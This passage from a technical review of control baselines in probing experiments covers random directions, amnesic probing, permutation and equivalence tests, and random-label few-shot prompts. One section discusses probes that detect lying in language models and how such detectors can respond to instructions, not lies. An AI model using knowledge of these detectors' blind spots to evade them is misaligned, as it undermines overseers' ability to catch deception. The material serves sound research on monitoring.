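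In the toy model, this amounts to adding a second vector whose sign depends on the word. If that vector is much longer than m, the projection onto a random direction depends mostly on the word and classifies truth with about 50 percent accuracy, even though the best direction may still be almost perfect. A low score from random directions therefore doesn't indicate that truth is absent. Roger found a similar difference between probes on GPT-J's last layer, where adding a phrase such as "That's right!" after the answer made CCS much worse but didn't affect supervised probes.

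Farquhar and colleagues prove that a probe for any yes-or-no property of the questions can reach the lowest possible CCS loss. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that normalisation removes the most prominent difference within the pairs, but the next most prominent need not be knowledge. A better search algorithm doesn't solve this. Schouten and Bloem (2025) removed CCS's sensitivity to its random starting weights by rewriting it as an eigenvalue problem with an exact solution, and their version performed similarly to the original.

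### Deleting random directions

To test whether a model uses a property, researchers can delete it from the activations and see whether the output gets worse. Elazar and colleagues introduced this method in 2021 as *amnesic probing*. Since deleting any directions may make the output worse, their control deletes the same number of random ones.

Random directions overlap with the target here too. If the target is a vector of length 1 in d dimensions, its squared length is the sum of its squared components along any d perpendicular axes. When the axes are chosen at random, each squared component averages 1/d, so deleting k of the axes removes k/d of the squared length on average. In 768 dimensions, deleting 100 axes removes about 13 percent.

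*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats the experiment on BERT with several ways of deleting a property. Elazar and colleagues had used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a classifier for the property, deletes the directions it uses, and repeats until classifiers fail. Mean projection needs to delete only one direction per class, which it computes from the class averages. The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which was 94.12 percent before any deletion. The overlap is k/d, where d is 768, the number of dimensions in BERT.

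| Method and property | Directions deleted | Average overlap of random directions with target | Accuracy, property deleted | Accuracy, random directions deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, grammatical relation | 779 | 100% | 8.74 | 4.67 |
| INLP, fine part of speech | 765 | 99.6% | 14.60 | 4.86 |
| INLP, coarse part of speech | 240 | 31% | 72.95 | 90.21 |
| Mean projection, grammatical relation | 41 | 5.3% | 79.49 | 93.98 |
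| Mean projection, fine part of speech | 45 | 5.9% | 65.39 | 93.85 |
| Mean projection, coarse part of speech | 12 | 1.6% | 86.87 | 94.05 |

With INLP, random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion in two of three cases. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues rightly say that this rules out a causal conclusion. It is also not evidence that BERT ignores grammar, because deleting 765 of 768 directions at random removes nearly all of the grammatical information along with nearly everything else.

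At the other end of the table, deleting 45 random directions as a control lowers the score by only 0.27 points, while deleting the 45 directions that carry fine-grained part-of-speech information lowers it by 28.73. LEACE, a method that provably removes all linear information about a property, gave the same pattern.

The overlap overstates the leak at moderate values of k. Deleting 100 of 768 directions shortens the target vector by only about 7 percent, so a linear readout can usually still detect it. In the experiment, a 31 percent overlap coincided with a loss of 3.9 points. The control becomes useless only when k is so large that little of the space is left.

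A small random deletion may instead remove too little. Class averages tend to differ along directions where the activations vary a lot, and random directions mostly miss these. Deleting 45 targeted directions can therefore remove much more of the total variation than deleting 45 random ones, whether or not the property matters. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues address this with another check from the original method, giving the model the correct labels after the deletion. Accuracy rose to about 97 percent with mean projection, so the missing property explains much of the loss. This is above the original 94.12 percent, so the labels may also have added information that the model never had.

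### Truth and deception probes since CCS

Many later comparisons of truth probes have no random baseline. *How well do truth probes generalise?* trained about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, using eight methods and 18 datasets. In the middle and late layers, 36 percent of the probes recovered more than 80 percent of the accuracy of the best probe trained on the test dataset. This measure does not correct for guessing. If the best probe is 95 percent accurate, a coin flip recovers 53 percent of that accuracy, and a random direction as good as Roger's recovers 79 percent. When a commenter asked about random probes, the author expected them to do poorly but had not reported a test.

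*The Geometry of Lies* (2026), which tests directions for detecting deception, has the best documented random baseline in recent work. It compares each direction's AUROC with those of 1,000 random directions on the same examples. The central 95 percent of the random scores form a band, and a direction clears it only if its AUROC is at least 0.01 above the upper edge. This accounts for random directions that score well by chance, which an average would hide.

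A score inside the band does not mean that the activations lack information about lying, because the band tests whether a direction outperforms random ones. In the toy model at a length of s√d, the band would extend up to an AUROC of 0.997, so a direction with an AUROC of 0.99 would fall inside it despite separating true from false almost perfectly.

*The Geometry of Lies* also compares its persona directions with directions built the same way from 35 randomly drawn roles. These role directions match the persona directions more closely than random directions do, but they are also more likely to carry information about deception. Another control runs the base model on the same transcripts as the fine-tuned model. If a detector works only on the fine-tuned model's activations, it must be responding to something other than the text.

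*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) removes the target from the examples in its control. Its probes normally distinguish models told to answer truthfully from models told to lie. In the control, the responses state no value, so none can be a lie, yet the probes still separate the two instructions. A high score on the original task may therefore come from recognising the instruction. A random direction would not reveal this, because it may pick up the instruction as easily as the lie.

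## How to test whether a control is empty

A control can look random and still carry target information, so researchers need to test it before they subtract its score. The six tests below check for different kinds of leak. A leaky control can pass any one of them, and the last column gives the reasons.

| Test | What it can detect | Why it can miss a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the target from the control | Any information the probe can use | Too few test items |
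| Repeat with stronger probes and more data | Information that a weak probe can't read | An even stronger probe might succeed |
| Measure overlap with the original | Parts that the perturbation left in place | Information can survive without overlap |
| Destroy the signal in stages | A control that stops short of the floor | The most altered version may not be the emptiest |
| Hold out whole groups | Memorised identities | New items may resemble the training items |
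| Plant an effect of known size | The share of the effect that subtraction removes | Real data may behave differently |

### Predicting the target from the control

The most direct test treats the control as if it were the representation under study. The researcher trains a probe to predict the target from the control, scores it on new items, and compares the score with a floor. To find the floor, the researcher permutes the labels, retrains and rescores the probe, and repeats this many times. If B is the number of permutations, the p-value is

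p = (1 + number of permuted scores at least as high as the real one) / (1 + B)

Retraining the probe for each permutation helps avoid false positives. *Excess Separability*, the August 2026 paper on benchmark contamination, compared two tests on synthetic data that contained no effect. Resampling the test items while keeping the trained probe fixed gave false positives in 3.0 to 8.7 percent of cases, depending on the setting, compared with 2.0 to 2.5 percent for permuting the labels and retraining. With ridge regression, a linear method whose predictions are weighted sums of the training labels, each retraining takes only one matrix multiplication. For 1,000 items per class and 2,048 dimensions, 2,000 permutations took 2.4 seconds after a setup of 6.5 seconds. Ordinary retraining was projected to take 1.9 hours.

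A single permutation of the labels can give a misleading floor. In the blog post *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, Leung (2026) trained linear probes on the language model Gemma 3 1B to tell positive adjectives from negative ones in fixed sentence templates. The classes were balanced, so a probe trained on shuffled labels should score about 0.5, and selectivity should not exceed 0.5 by much. But selectivity reached 0.73 at layer 3, where the real probe scored at or near 1.000, so the shuffled probe scored only about 0.27, possibly because the prompts form two well-separated groups. A probe fitted to shuffled labels points in a nearly arbitrary direction, and if Leung scored it against the true labels, it would get most of a group right or most of it wrong. Random directions did the same in the toy model of truth probes. Averaging over many permutations removes most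 of this variation.

### What a non-significant result leaves open

Suppose a probe can reach 55 percent accuracy from the control on a balanced two-class task, 5 points above chance. With 200 test items, a one-sided test at the 5 percent level detects this leak only about 41 percent of the time. The other 59 percent of the time, the researcher may wrongly call the control empty.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first decides how large a leak would be tolerable, and accepts the control only if the data rule out anything larger. For an observed accuracy p on n independent items, the one-sided 95 percent upper bound is approximately

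p + 1.645 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 2,000 balanced items and an observed accuracy of 50.0 percent, the bound is 51.8 percent, so the researcher can exclude a leak of more than 2 points for that probe. With 200 items, the same accuracy gives a bound of 55.8 percent, so a leak of over 5 points could still be present.

Even 2,000 items are rather few for a 2-point limit. An empty control's score varies around 50.0 by chance, and the control passes only if it scores below about 50.2, which happens 56 percent of the time. An 80 percent chance of passing requires about 3,900 items.

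The tolerable leak depends on the size of the effect. A 2-point leak hides a twentieth of a 40-point effect but two thirds of a 3-point effect. The upper bound on the control's score also limits how far the measured difference can understate the true effect. If that bound is 1.8 points above the floor and the measured difference is 5 points, the true effect is at most 6.8 points, ignoring sampling error in the 5 points.

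The calculation assumes independent test items. Errors tend to be correlated across words from the same sentence or repeated uses of one adjective, so 2,000 such tokens may be equivalent to far fewer independent ones. The bound also applies to only one trained probe, so it is worth repeating the test with probes trained on different samples.

Accuracy can also hide a leak when the classes are unbalanced. Suppose 90 percent of words are nouns, and the control divides the words into two equal groups, one 95 percent nouns and the other 85 percent. The best guess is "noun" in both groups, so the probe scores 90 percent, the same as it would without the control. But the group still provides about 0.02 bits of information about the label. Scoring the probe by the log-probability it assigns to the right label would reveal the leak.

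### Stronger probes and more data

In *Bird's Eye*, Hou and Sachan (2021) studied whether BERT encodes whole graphs, such as the tree of grammatical links between the words of a sentence. They turned each graph into vectors, one per node (a word or concept), using a method that gives linked nodes similar vectors. They then checked whether probes could recover the links from these vectors. The table shows the AUROC (0.5 is chance) for perceptrons of different depths.

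| Hidden layers in the probe | Syntax tree | Graph of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 0.562 | 0.562 |
| 1 | 0.633 | 0.549 |
| 2 | 0.964 | 0.880 |
| 3 | 0.978 | 0.926 |

The vectors came from the graphs, so they contained the information, but a researcher who tried only the first two probes might have taken the vectors for a nearly empty control. Two linked words have similar vectors, and the linear probe can't detect that similarity. It scores a pair of words with vectors a and b as w₁·a + w₂·b, so the contribution of a doesn't depend on b.

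Leung's second experiment has the same feature. The label was the sentiment of a phrase that might contain a negation, so "not terrible" counted as positive. Neither the adjective nor the negation predicts the label by itself, because each occurs equally often in both classes. A linear probe on the input embeddings, averaged over the prompt, scored 0.500. The average still contains both the adjective and the negation, so a probe with a hidden layer could in principle combine them to recover the label. The test set had only 64 prompts, and the upper confidence bound for a score of 0.500 on 64 independent items is about 0.60.

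*Excess Separability* notes among its limitations that a null result from a linear probe shows only that the information isn't linearly readable at the location probed. At a minimum, the test on the control should use the same kind of probe as the main experiment, with at least as much training data. Repeating the test with a more powerful probe shows how much margin the null result has. More data can matter as much as a stronger probe, as it did for Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM.

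The search for target signal in a control has no natural end, because a more powerful probe may always find more. But researchers only need a control that is empty for the probes whose scores they intend to subtract.

### Overlap with the original

If the control is a perturbed version of the real data, researchers can directly measure what the perturbation left in place. For shuffled text, they can count how many pairs of neighboring words are still adjacent. For a rearranged syntax tree, they can count the links it shares with the original. For altered vectors, they can compute their cosine similarity to the originals.

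These figures need a comparison with chance. Take a tree of n words, which has n − 1 links, and assign the words to its nodes at random. There are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs of words, so the rearranged tree contains any given original link with probability

(n − 1) / [n(n − 1)/2] = 2/n

A five-word sentence keeps 40 percent of its links on average, while a 20-word sentence keeps 10 percent. The cosine between two unrelated vectors in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d in size, which is 0.09 in 128 dimensions. An overlap clearly above these values suggests that the perturbation has failed somewhere, perhaps because of a bug or a constraint on the shuffle.

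Low overlap with the original data is much weaker evidence that a control is empty than the prediction test provides. If a researcher swaps the two labels throughout a dataset, none of the new labels matches the old one, but anyone who knows about the swap can recover all the old labels. If the researcher instead applies the same random rotation to every representation, the average cosine similarity between the rotated vectors and their originals is near zero, but a linear probe retrained on the rotated vectors can do as well as before. Overlap is a useful quick check for obvious failures, but a control that passes it still needs the prediction test.

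### Destroying the signal in stages

A single control gives only one score. A series of controls that remove more and more of the signal, from none to all of it, shows whether the score falls as the signal disappears and whether it reaches the floor. Hou and Sachan built such a series to check their method of estimating mutual information.

Their method trains a small neural network to estimate how much information BERT's vectors X have about the graph vectors Z. They place the estimate between two *control bounds*. The lower bound uses random vectors R, which are independent of the graph, and the upper bound uses the graph vectors themselves, with a little added noise to keep the value finite. The reported score is

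[Î(X; Z) − Î(R; Z)] / [Î(Z; Z) − Î(R; Z)]

where Î is an estimate of mutual information. The score is 0 if X does no better than random vectors and 1 if it does as well as the graph vectors. In their experiments, the estimate for the random control was less than one thousandth of the upper bound, in absolute value.

The random vectors carry no information about the graph by construction, so this result tests the estimator, not the control. The test is still useful because Hou and Sachan scored the network on its own training data, where a flexible network could have found information that wasn't there. A broken estimator that always returned zero would also have passed, but their series of noisy vectors can help detect one. They mixed the graph vectors with increasing amounts of random noise and measured how much information the mixture retained. The cosines in the table follow from the mixing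 formula if the graph vectors have the same scale as the noise.

| Share of noise | Cosine with original | Syntax tree, % of upper bound | Graph of meaning, % of upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 20% | 0.97 | 74.10 | 63.29 |
| 40% | 0.83 | 49.53 | 32.70 |
| 60% | 0.55 | 29.46 | 9.36 |
| 80% | 0.24 | 12.25 | 0.94 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 2.07 | 0.02 |
| 100% | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

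The estimate falls steadily and reaches zero only when no signal is left. At 90 percent noise, the vectors for the graph of meaning would pass the one-thousandth check, although a tenth of the mixture is still the original. Passing this check, like passing the equivalence test, therefore means that the estimated leak is small relative to the upper bound. It doesn't prove that the leak is zero.

### Random labels in few-shot prompts

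A dispute about few-shot prompting shows how much the choice of stages matters. A language model can often perform a task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, called demonstrations, such as film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative". In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested whether the labels have to be correct. They used six language models on 26 datasets, with 16 demonstrations per prompt, and had each model choose answers in two ways. The *direct* method picks the most likely label for the input, and the *channel* method picks the label that makes the input most likely.

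Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by only 0 to 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice tasks. Min and colleagues concluded that the models hardly rely on the correct pairing of inputs and labels.

A prompt with random labels isn't empty, however. A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab describes demonstrations as helping the model locate a task that it learned in pretraining, and lists four sources of information in them: the inputs, the outputs, the format and the pairing. Random labels destroy only the pairing. Min and colleagues removed the other parts too:

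- Replacing the inputs with random sentences from other text cost a further 3 to 16 points, except in one model trained specially on prompts with demonstrations and used with the direct method.
- Replacing the labels with random English words cost 5 to 16 points more than random labels with the direct method, but at most 2 with the channel method.
- Showing only inputs or only labels, which destroys the format, brought performance close to that of a prompt with no demonstrations, or below it.

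Random labels are therefore a reasonable control for measuring the effect of pairing inputs with their correct labels, but a leaky one for measuring the effect of demonstrations as a whole. The control for that overall effect should be a prompt with no demonstrations.

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, disputed the finding about pairing. They varied the share of correct labels in the demonstrations and fitted a straight line to the resulting accuracies, a method that treats the slope as the model's sensitivity to correct labels. Over 17 classification datasets, accuracy fell by up to 0.309 points for each point of label correctness, depending on the setup. For individual datasets, the slope ranged from slightly negative to 0.815, on a hate speech dataset. They also defined a ratio,

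(score with correct labels − score with random labels) / (score with correct labels − score with no demonstrations)

which is the share of the demonstrations' benefit that disappears when the labels become random. The remainder is the share that a random-label control would wrongly subtract if the question were whether demonstrations help.

Min and colleagues had also varied the share of correct labels, and found mostly flat results. With only incorrect labels, three of the four combinations of model and task they tested kept 92 to 100 percent of the benefit of demonstrations. The fourth, GPT-J on classification, lost nearly 10 points. Their disagreement with Yoo and colleagues comes partly from different settings. Yoo and colleagues found that the channel method reduces sensitivity to label correctness, and that averages over datasets hide large differences. They also found that sensitivity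 was low mainly on tasks where the model performed poorly even with correct labels. A flat result on such a task is weak evidence, because there was hardly any effect to destroy.

In a two-class task, labels that are all wrong carry as much information about the pairing as labels that are all right, because each one identifies the correct answer by elimination. If the task is balanced, a label that is correct with probability q carries 1 − h(q) bits, where h(q) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability q. This is 1 bit at 100 percent correct, 0.19 at 75 percent, zero at 50 percent and 1 bit again at zero percent, so the emptiest prompt has half of its labels correct. A straight line from 100 to zero percent correct combines the loss of correct information with the addition of misleading information.

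With unbalanced classes, incorrect labels can also lower accuracy even if the model ignores which label is paired with which input. Suppose 90 percent of the items in a two-class dataset belong to class A, and a model always answers with the most common label in its prompt. It answers A and scores 90 percent when the prompt's labels are correct, but answers B and scores 10 percent when they are all incorrect. Yoo and colleagues suspected that such shifts in label frequencies raised some of their slopes, and repeated the experiment with equal numbers of each label in the demonstrations. The slopes on the unbalanced datasets fell, but were still 0.189 for GPT-NeoX and 0.308 for GPT-J, so correct pairing seems to matter even without the shift.

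Another experiment by Yoo and colleagues helps explain the small average effect. They replaced the labels with letters, numbers or unrelated words but kept the pairing consistent, so that "1" might always stand for "positive". Models did better with these prompts than with random labels, so they can learn a pairing from the prompt. With ordinary labels, models can often match inputs to labels without demonstrations, so correct demonstrations add little information. The difference in performance between correct and random labels measures what the pairing adds to the information the model already has, much as a conditional probe would.

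In a later version of their paper, Min and colleagues kept their overall conclusion but acknowledged that individual datasets can differ. They reported a gap of nearly 14 points for GPT-J on a set of financial news sentences and cited the finding that reversed labels substantially lower performance. They also called for more work on how much models need correct labels. The two papers are compatible if correct pairing adds little on average in some settings and a lot in others.

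### Holding out whole groups

If a control's score comes from memorised identities, it should fall when the test set contains only new identities. For part-of-speech probing, a researcher can split the data by word type, so that every occurrence of "run" is in either the training set or the test set. If the control task assigns a random label to each word type, no probe can then predict the test labels better than chance. The same split on the real task shows how much of the probe's accuracy carries over to words outside the training set.

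This split doesn't remove all the signal that comes from the word alone. In Leung's first experiment, none of the sentiment words in the 48 test prompts appeared in the 144 training prompts, but the probe still scored 1.000 on Gemma's input embeddings, before any layer had processed the prompt. Leung explains that words such as "glorious" and "wonderful" have similar vectors, so the probe could classify a new word by its neighbors.

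Leung then added negation to the task. The same adjective is now positive in some prompts and negative in others, so its neighbors no longer help. Accuracy was 0.500 at the embeddings and rose over the next layers, reaching 1.000 by layer 8. Adding negation is a good way to test for information that a model builds from context, but it also changes the target, so these results don't show how much the later layers contribute to recognising the sentiment of a single word.

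Whole-group splits also make the real task harder, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean a nuisance inflated the original one. Reporting the scores for both splits lets readers see how much of the score depends on familiar words.

### Planting an effect of known size

In the tests so far, the researcher has to infer the size of a leak. With synthetic data, the researcher can set the true effect and measure how much of it the subtraction removes. The procedure has four steps:

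1. Take activations with no relation to a set of random labels, either by generating them or by assigning new labels to real activations.
2. Add a fixed vector to the activations with one label and subtract it from those with the other.
3. Apply the control's transformation to the altered activations, and probe both versions.
4. Divide the control's gain over the floor by the gain of the full activations. The result is the share of the planted effect that the control absorbs.

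Suppose a control randomly projects 1,024 dimensions onto 64, similar to the compression Yu and colleagues used, and the noise is Gaussian and equally strong in every dimension. The projection then typically keeps √(64/1,024), or a quarter, of the planted vector's length. For a vector of length a, measured in standard deviations of the noise, the best linear probe scores Φ(a) on the full activations and about Φ(a/4) on the projection, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

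| Length of planted vector | Full activations | Projection | Share absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1 | 59.9 | 29% |
| 2 | 97.7 | 69.1 | 40% |
| 4 | nearly 100 | 84.1 | 68% |
| 8 | nearly 100 | 97.7 | 95% |

The same control absorbs between 29 and 95 percent of the effect, depending on the effect's strength. Accuracy on the full activations can't exceed 100 percent, while accuracy on the projection keeps improving as the effect gets stronger. Researchers should therefore plant effects of several sizes, including one close to the size they expect to find.

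Ecologists have faced the same problem. To test whether competition affects which species live together, they compare real islands with random communities drawn from a list of species. If the list contains only species that survived competition in the region, the random communities already reflect the effects of that competition. Colwell and Winkler named this the "Narcissus effect" in *A null model for null models in biogeography* (1984).

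In an invented example, a mainland has 20 pairs of rival species, and rivals never share an island. Competition has already eliminated one member of 15 pairs from the whole archipelago, leaving five complete pairs. If each species reaches a given island with probability one half, chance alone would put an average of 5 complete pairs there when species are drawn from the mainland list (20 × 1/4), but only 1.25 when they are drawn from the survivors (5 × 1/4). The real island has none, so the shortfall is 5 pairs with the first list and 1.25 with the second. The survivor list hides three quarters of the effect because competition has already removed species from it.

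The problem has persisted in ecology. *The tangled link between β- and γ-diversity* (2016) argues that a Narcissus effect weakens statistical inferences about how species composition varies between places. In a review of null models, Gotelli and Ulrich (2012) recommend testing them on artificial data with specified levels of pattern and randomness. In probing, Korznikov and colleagues run a similar risk because they drew their random dictionary directions to match the covariance of the real activations.

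*Excess Separability* planted effects in generated data to find the smallest signal its method could detect. Some of the data had simple independent layers, and the rest had features of real transformers, such as noise that accumulates from layer to layer. At a planted strength of 1.5 on the paper's scale, the method detected the effect in 86 percent of runs on the simple data and 78 percent on the more realistic data. At a strength of 3, it detected the effect in every run. The paper recommends reporting this detection limit with any null result, so that readers know how large an effect could have been missed.

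The synthetic data can make a method look worse or better than it is. In an early version of the paper's simulations, the surface differences between items depended directly on their labels. The method estimates such differences from items that all have the same label, so it could not detect them and looked useless. The later simulations gave the method a better measure of surface differences than real text provides, so they did not show how noisy its correction would be in practice.

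### A control in two parts

It is hard to build one control that does everything, so it makes sense to use two. *Excess Separability* uses random labels and a classifier for the surface differences between seen and unseen benchmark items. The random labels reveal faults in the procedure, such as test items that influence how the training data is scaled. The surface classifier shows how well the two sets can be told apart without the model's later layers.

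The surface classifier combines averaged input embeddings, short character sequences, simple statistics such as text length, and the probabilities that an unrelated language model assigns to the text. On WikiMIA, whose two sets come from different periods, it reached about 86 percent accuracy. On training and validation text from the Pile, a large text collection, it scored between 49.0 and 52.1 percent. A probe's success on WikiMIA is therefore hard to interpret, and subtracting the classifier's 86 percent would remove any sign of contamination that correlates with the date. The paper draws no conclusion in such cases and favors comparisons in which the model's training items were chosen at random, because the surface differences should then be negligible.

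The random-label probe should score at the floor, and a higher score means something is wrong. The surface classifier may score well above the floor, because its purpose is to measure a nuisance. Keeping the two scores separate avoids treating the surface classifier's score as an empty baseline.

### Emptiness against matching

Removing target information from a control often changes other things too. A noise vector may be longer or shorter than the original, a replacement may have a different number of dimensions, and random labels may be harder to learn than real ones. Each of these differences can affect the score even if neither version contains the target.

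The number of dimensions alone can create a false effect. *Excess Separability* used synthetic activations with 96 dimensions and no contamination, and varied the number of dimensions in the surface control while keeping the underlying difference between the sets fixed. The control's score fell from 65.2 percent with 96 dimensions to 57.0 percent with 1,200, because the useful direction is harder to learn in a larger space. When the paper subtracted the control's score from the highest score of any layer, the false-positive rate rose from 3 percent with the small control to 99 percent with the large one. In the simpler simulation, a baseline built from half as many items also raised the false-positive rate of the paper's improved method from 6.7 to 21.7 percent, but the more realistic simulation showed no such difference.

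Matching a control to the original representations can bring back information about the target. Suppose a researcher replaces each representation with a random vector of the same length. If nouns tend to have longer vectors, the control still carries some information about part of speech. Shuffling the lengths among the random vectors keeps the distribution of lengths but breaks the link to individual words. More generally, shuffling whole representations between items preserves their lengths, dimensions and distribution while removing any relation to the target.

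This solution doesn't work for nuisances that depend on the individual item. If a control C has to preserve a nuisance N, and N itself carries information about the target T, then by the data processing inequality

I(C; T) ≥ I(N; T)

A control that preserves N cannot be empty. The clearest example is word identity. For English, Pimentel and colleagues' probes extracted 3.22 bits about part of speech from fastText vectors, which depend only on the word, so a control that preserves the identity of every word must carry at least about that much information about part of speech. Heap and colleagues' noise control avoided this leak only by discarding token identity.

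A more closely matched control can also add uncertainty, so subtracting it may remove a bias but leave too much noise to draw a conclusion. *Excess Separability* estimates its surface baseline from another comparison, between items the model supposedly has not seen. On a real model that was deliberately contaminated, the baseline's estimated standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the permutation test. In the case that looked significant, the ratio was 1.31, so the combined standard deviation was √(1 + 1.31²), or about 1.65 times the original. Including the baseline's variation raised the p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

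When no control can be both matched and empty, using two imperfect ones can help, such as a corpus-wide shuffle and a shuffle within sentences. Comparing their results can show how much the conclusion depends on the choice of control.

### Reporting a leak that remains

If a control still leaks, researchers should report the floor, the control's score and the real score. Readers can then calculate the gain over the floor and over the control, and use whichever fits their question.

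The three scores also give a range for the effect of the target information. In Li and colleagues' part-of-speech test, for example, the random copy of GPT-2 scored 35.3 points above the floor. If the copy shares all of GPT-2's nuisances, and the contributions of the nuisances and the target information add together, the nuisances account for between none and all of those points. The effect of the target information in GPT-2 is then between 46.1 points, GPT-2's gain over the copy, and 81.4 points, its gain over the floor. The lower limit may be too high if the copy lacks a nuisance, for example if its vectors make words harder to memorise than GPT-2's do. Near 100 percent accuracy, overlapping contributions can make both limits unreliable.

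If a probe can receive both the control and the real representation, researchers should report a conditional estimate alongside these scores. They should also state which probes they tried on the control, how many independent test items they had, and the upper bound on the leak. Readers can check a statement such as "a linear probe scored 50.0 percent on 2,000 items, with an upper bound of 51.8", but "the control is uninformative" leaves out the probe and the margin.
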